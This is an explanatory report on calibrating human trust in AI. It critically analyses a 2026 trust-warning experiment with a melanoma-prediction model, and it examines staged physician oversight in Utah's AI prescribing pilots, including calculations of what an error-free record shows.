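There is less evidence on training than on displays. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study, by Johnson and colleagues, in which a training phase helped people reach a suitable level of trust. In some studies, calibration improved when people were told afterwards how they or the system had done, but this feedback made no difference in a study by Lu and Sarter.

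### Telling lay users about a model's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested whether a warning about a model's weaknesses improves calibration. They showed 15 predictions about skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a reliability score reflecting how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who best estimated the model's accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus.

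The five groups received different introductions to the model. The table gives the average ratings for trust and trustworthiness combined, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Introduction | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | 67 | 69 |
| **Two confident predictions** | 70 | 70 |
| **Two unsure predictions** | 71 | 73 |
| **One of each** | 71 | 72 |
| **One of each, and a warning** | 73 | 75 |

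The warning explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. People who read it trusted the predictions about 6 points more than people who saw no examples. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, such as people's general readiness to trust AI.

But the warned group had also seen two examples. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw one prediction of each kind but no warning. The difference between these groups was only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the warning itself raised trust, and no evidence that it lowered trust.

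It is also unclear whether the extra trust was an improvement. Ventura and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from six indicators of the model's performance, including its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The distance differed significantly between the warned group and the group without examples on three indicators for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The choice of indicator matters because a rise in trust from 67 to 73 brings people closer to an indicator value of 80 but further from one of 65. In all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy on the 15 cases people had seen, so by that measure there was little for the warning to correct.

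Each participant read an introduction and then saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained on average 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they read beforehand. They may be right, but the 31% is weak evidence. If everyone rated their trust at 70, and the model was right on 70% of one set and 90% of another, the set would explain all of the variation in distance even if nobody had noticed a difference. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

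Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The warning also gave them no easy way to tell which predictions were wrong. A better test would be whether the warning lowered trust in wrong predictions more than in right ones, which the average over 15 cases can't show.

People's ratings of trust correlated at 0.93 with their ratings of trustworthiness and at 0.87 with their estimates of accuracy. In future studies, researchers may therefore lose little by asking lay users to estimate a system's accuracy instead of rating their trust, and they can compare those estimates with its actual accuracy.

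### Freedom that depends on a record

An organisation can also decide how much freedom to give a system based on its record, regardless of how people feel about the system. Under this approach, called staged oversight, people check every decision at first and fewer as its record improves. This addresses both the overtrust that comes from a good first impression and the distrust that stops people from trying a system at all.

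In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the patients get them. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards, once a week. Later a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, although KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample at this stage.

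These reports define the stages by numbers of patients. If a stage ended after 100 patients whatever the physicians found, the AI's freedom would depend on how long it had been in use rather than how well it had done. In another Utah pilot, the state's Department of Commerce requires an AI from the company Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, physicians check random samples each month.

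We can work out how much such records show. If a system makes an error with probability *p*, its chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

The table also covers the worst records that would meet Legion's two pass marks, counting every disagreement as an error by the AI.

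| Record | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| **No errors in 100 cases** | 3.0% |
| **No errors in 250 cases** | 1.2% |
| **No errors in 500 cases** | 0.6% |
| **4 errors in 250 cases** | 3.6% |
| **9 errors in 1,000 cases** | 1.6% |

A perfect record over 100 patients is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 5%, but not against one of 1%, since a system that errs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100. Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the harm an error could do. It could be acceptable for an acne cream that may cause redness, but it probably isn't for a drug with dangerous interactions.

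The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. The acne pilot is open only to adults, but Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A record with adults would be weak evidence of how well the AI treats teenagers. An update to the AI would raise the same problem. An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, dealt with differences between drugs by keeping separate records. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the AI handles that class alone.

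The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record over 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Reviewers who have approved dozens of good prescriptions in a row may well become complacent, and a physician who shares the AI's blind spots will approve the resulting mistakes however carefully she checks. Reports of patient harm provide a separate check. Nolla has to send these to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

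Checking a fixed percentage of cases works poorly when there are few cases. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2%. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check a random 10%, they have about a 12% chance of missing all 20 errors. If it writes only 100, they check ten and have an 81% chance of missing both errors. A minimum number of checks per month would make a decline easier to detect in a small service.
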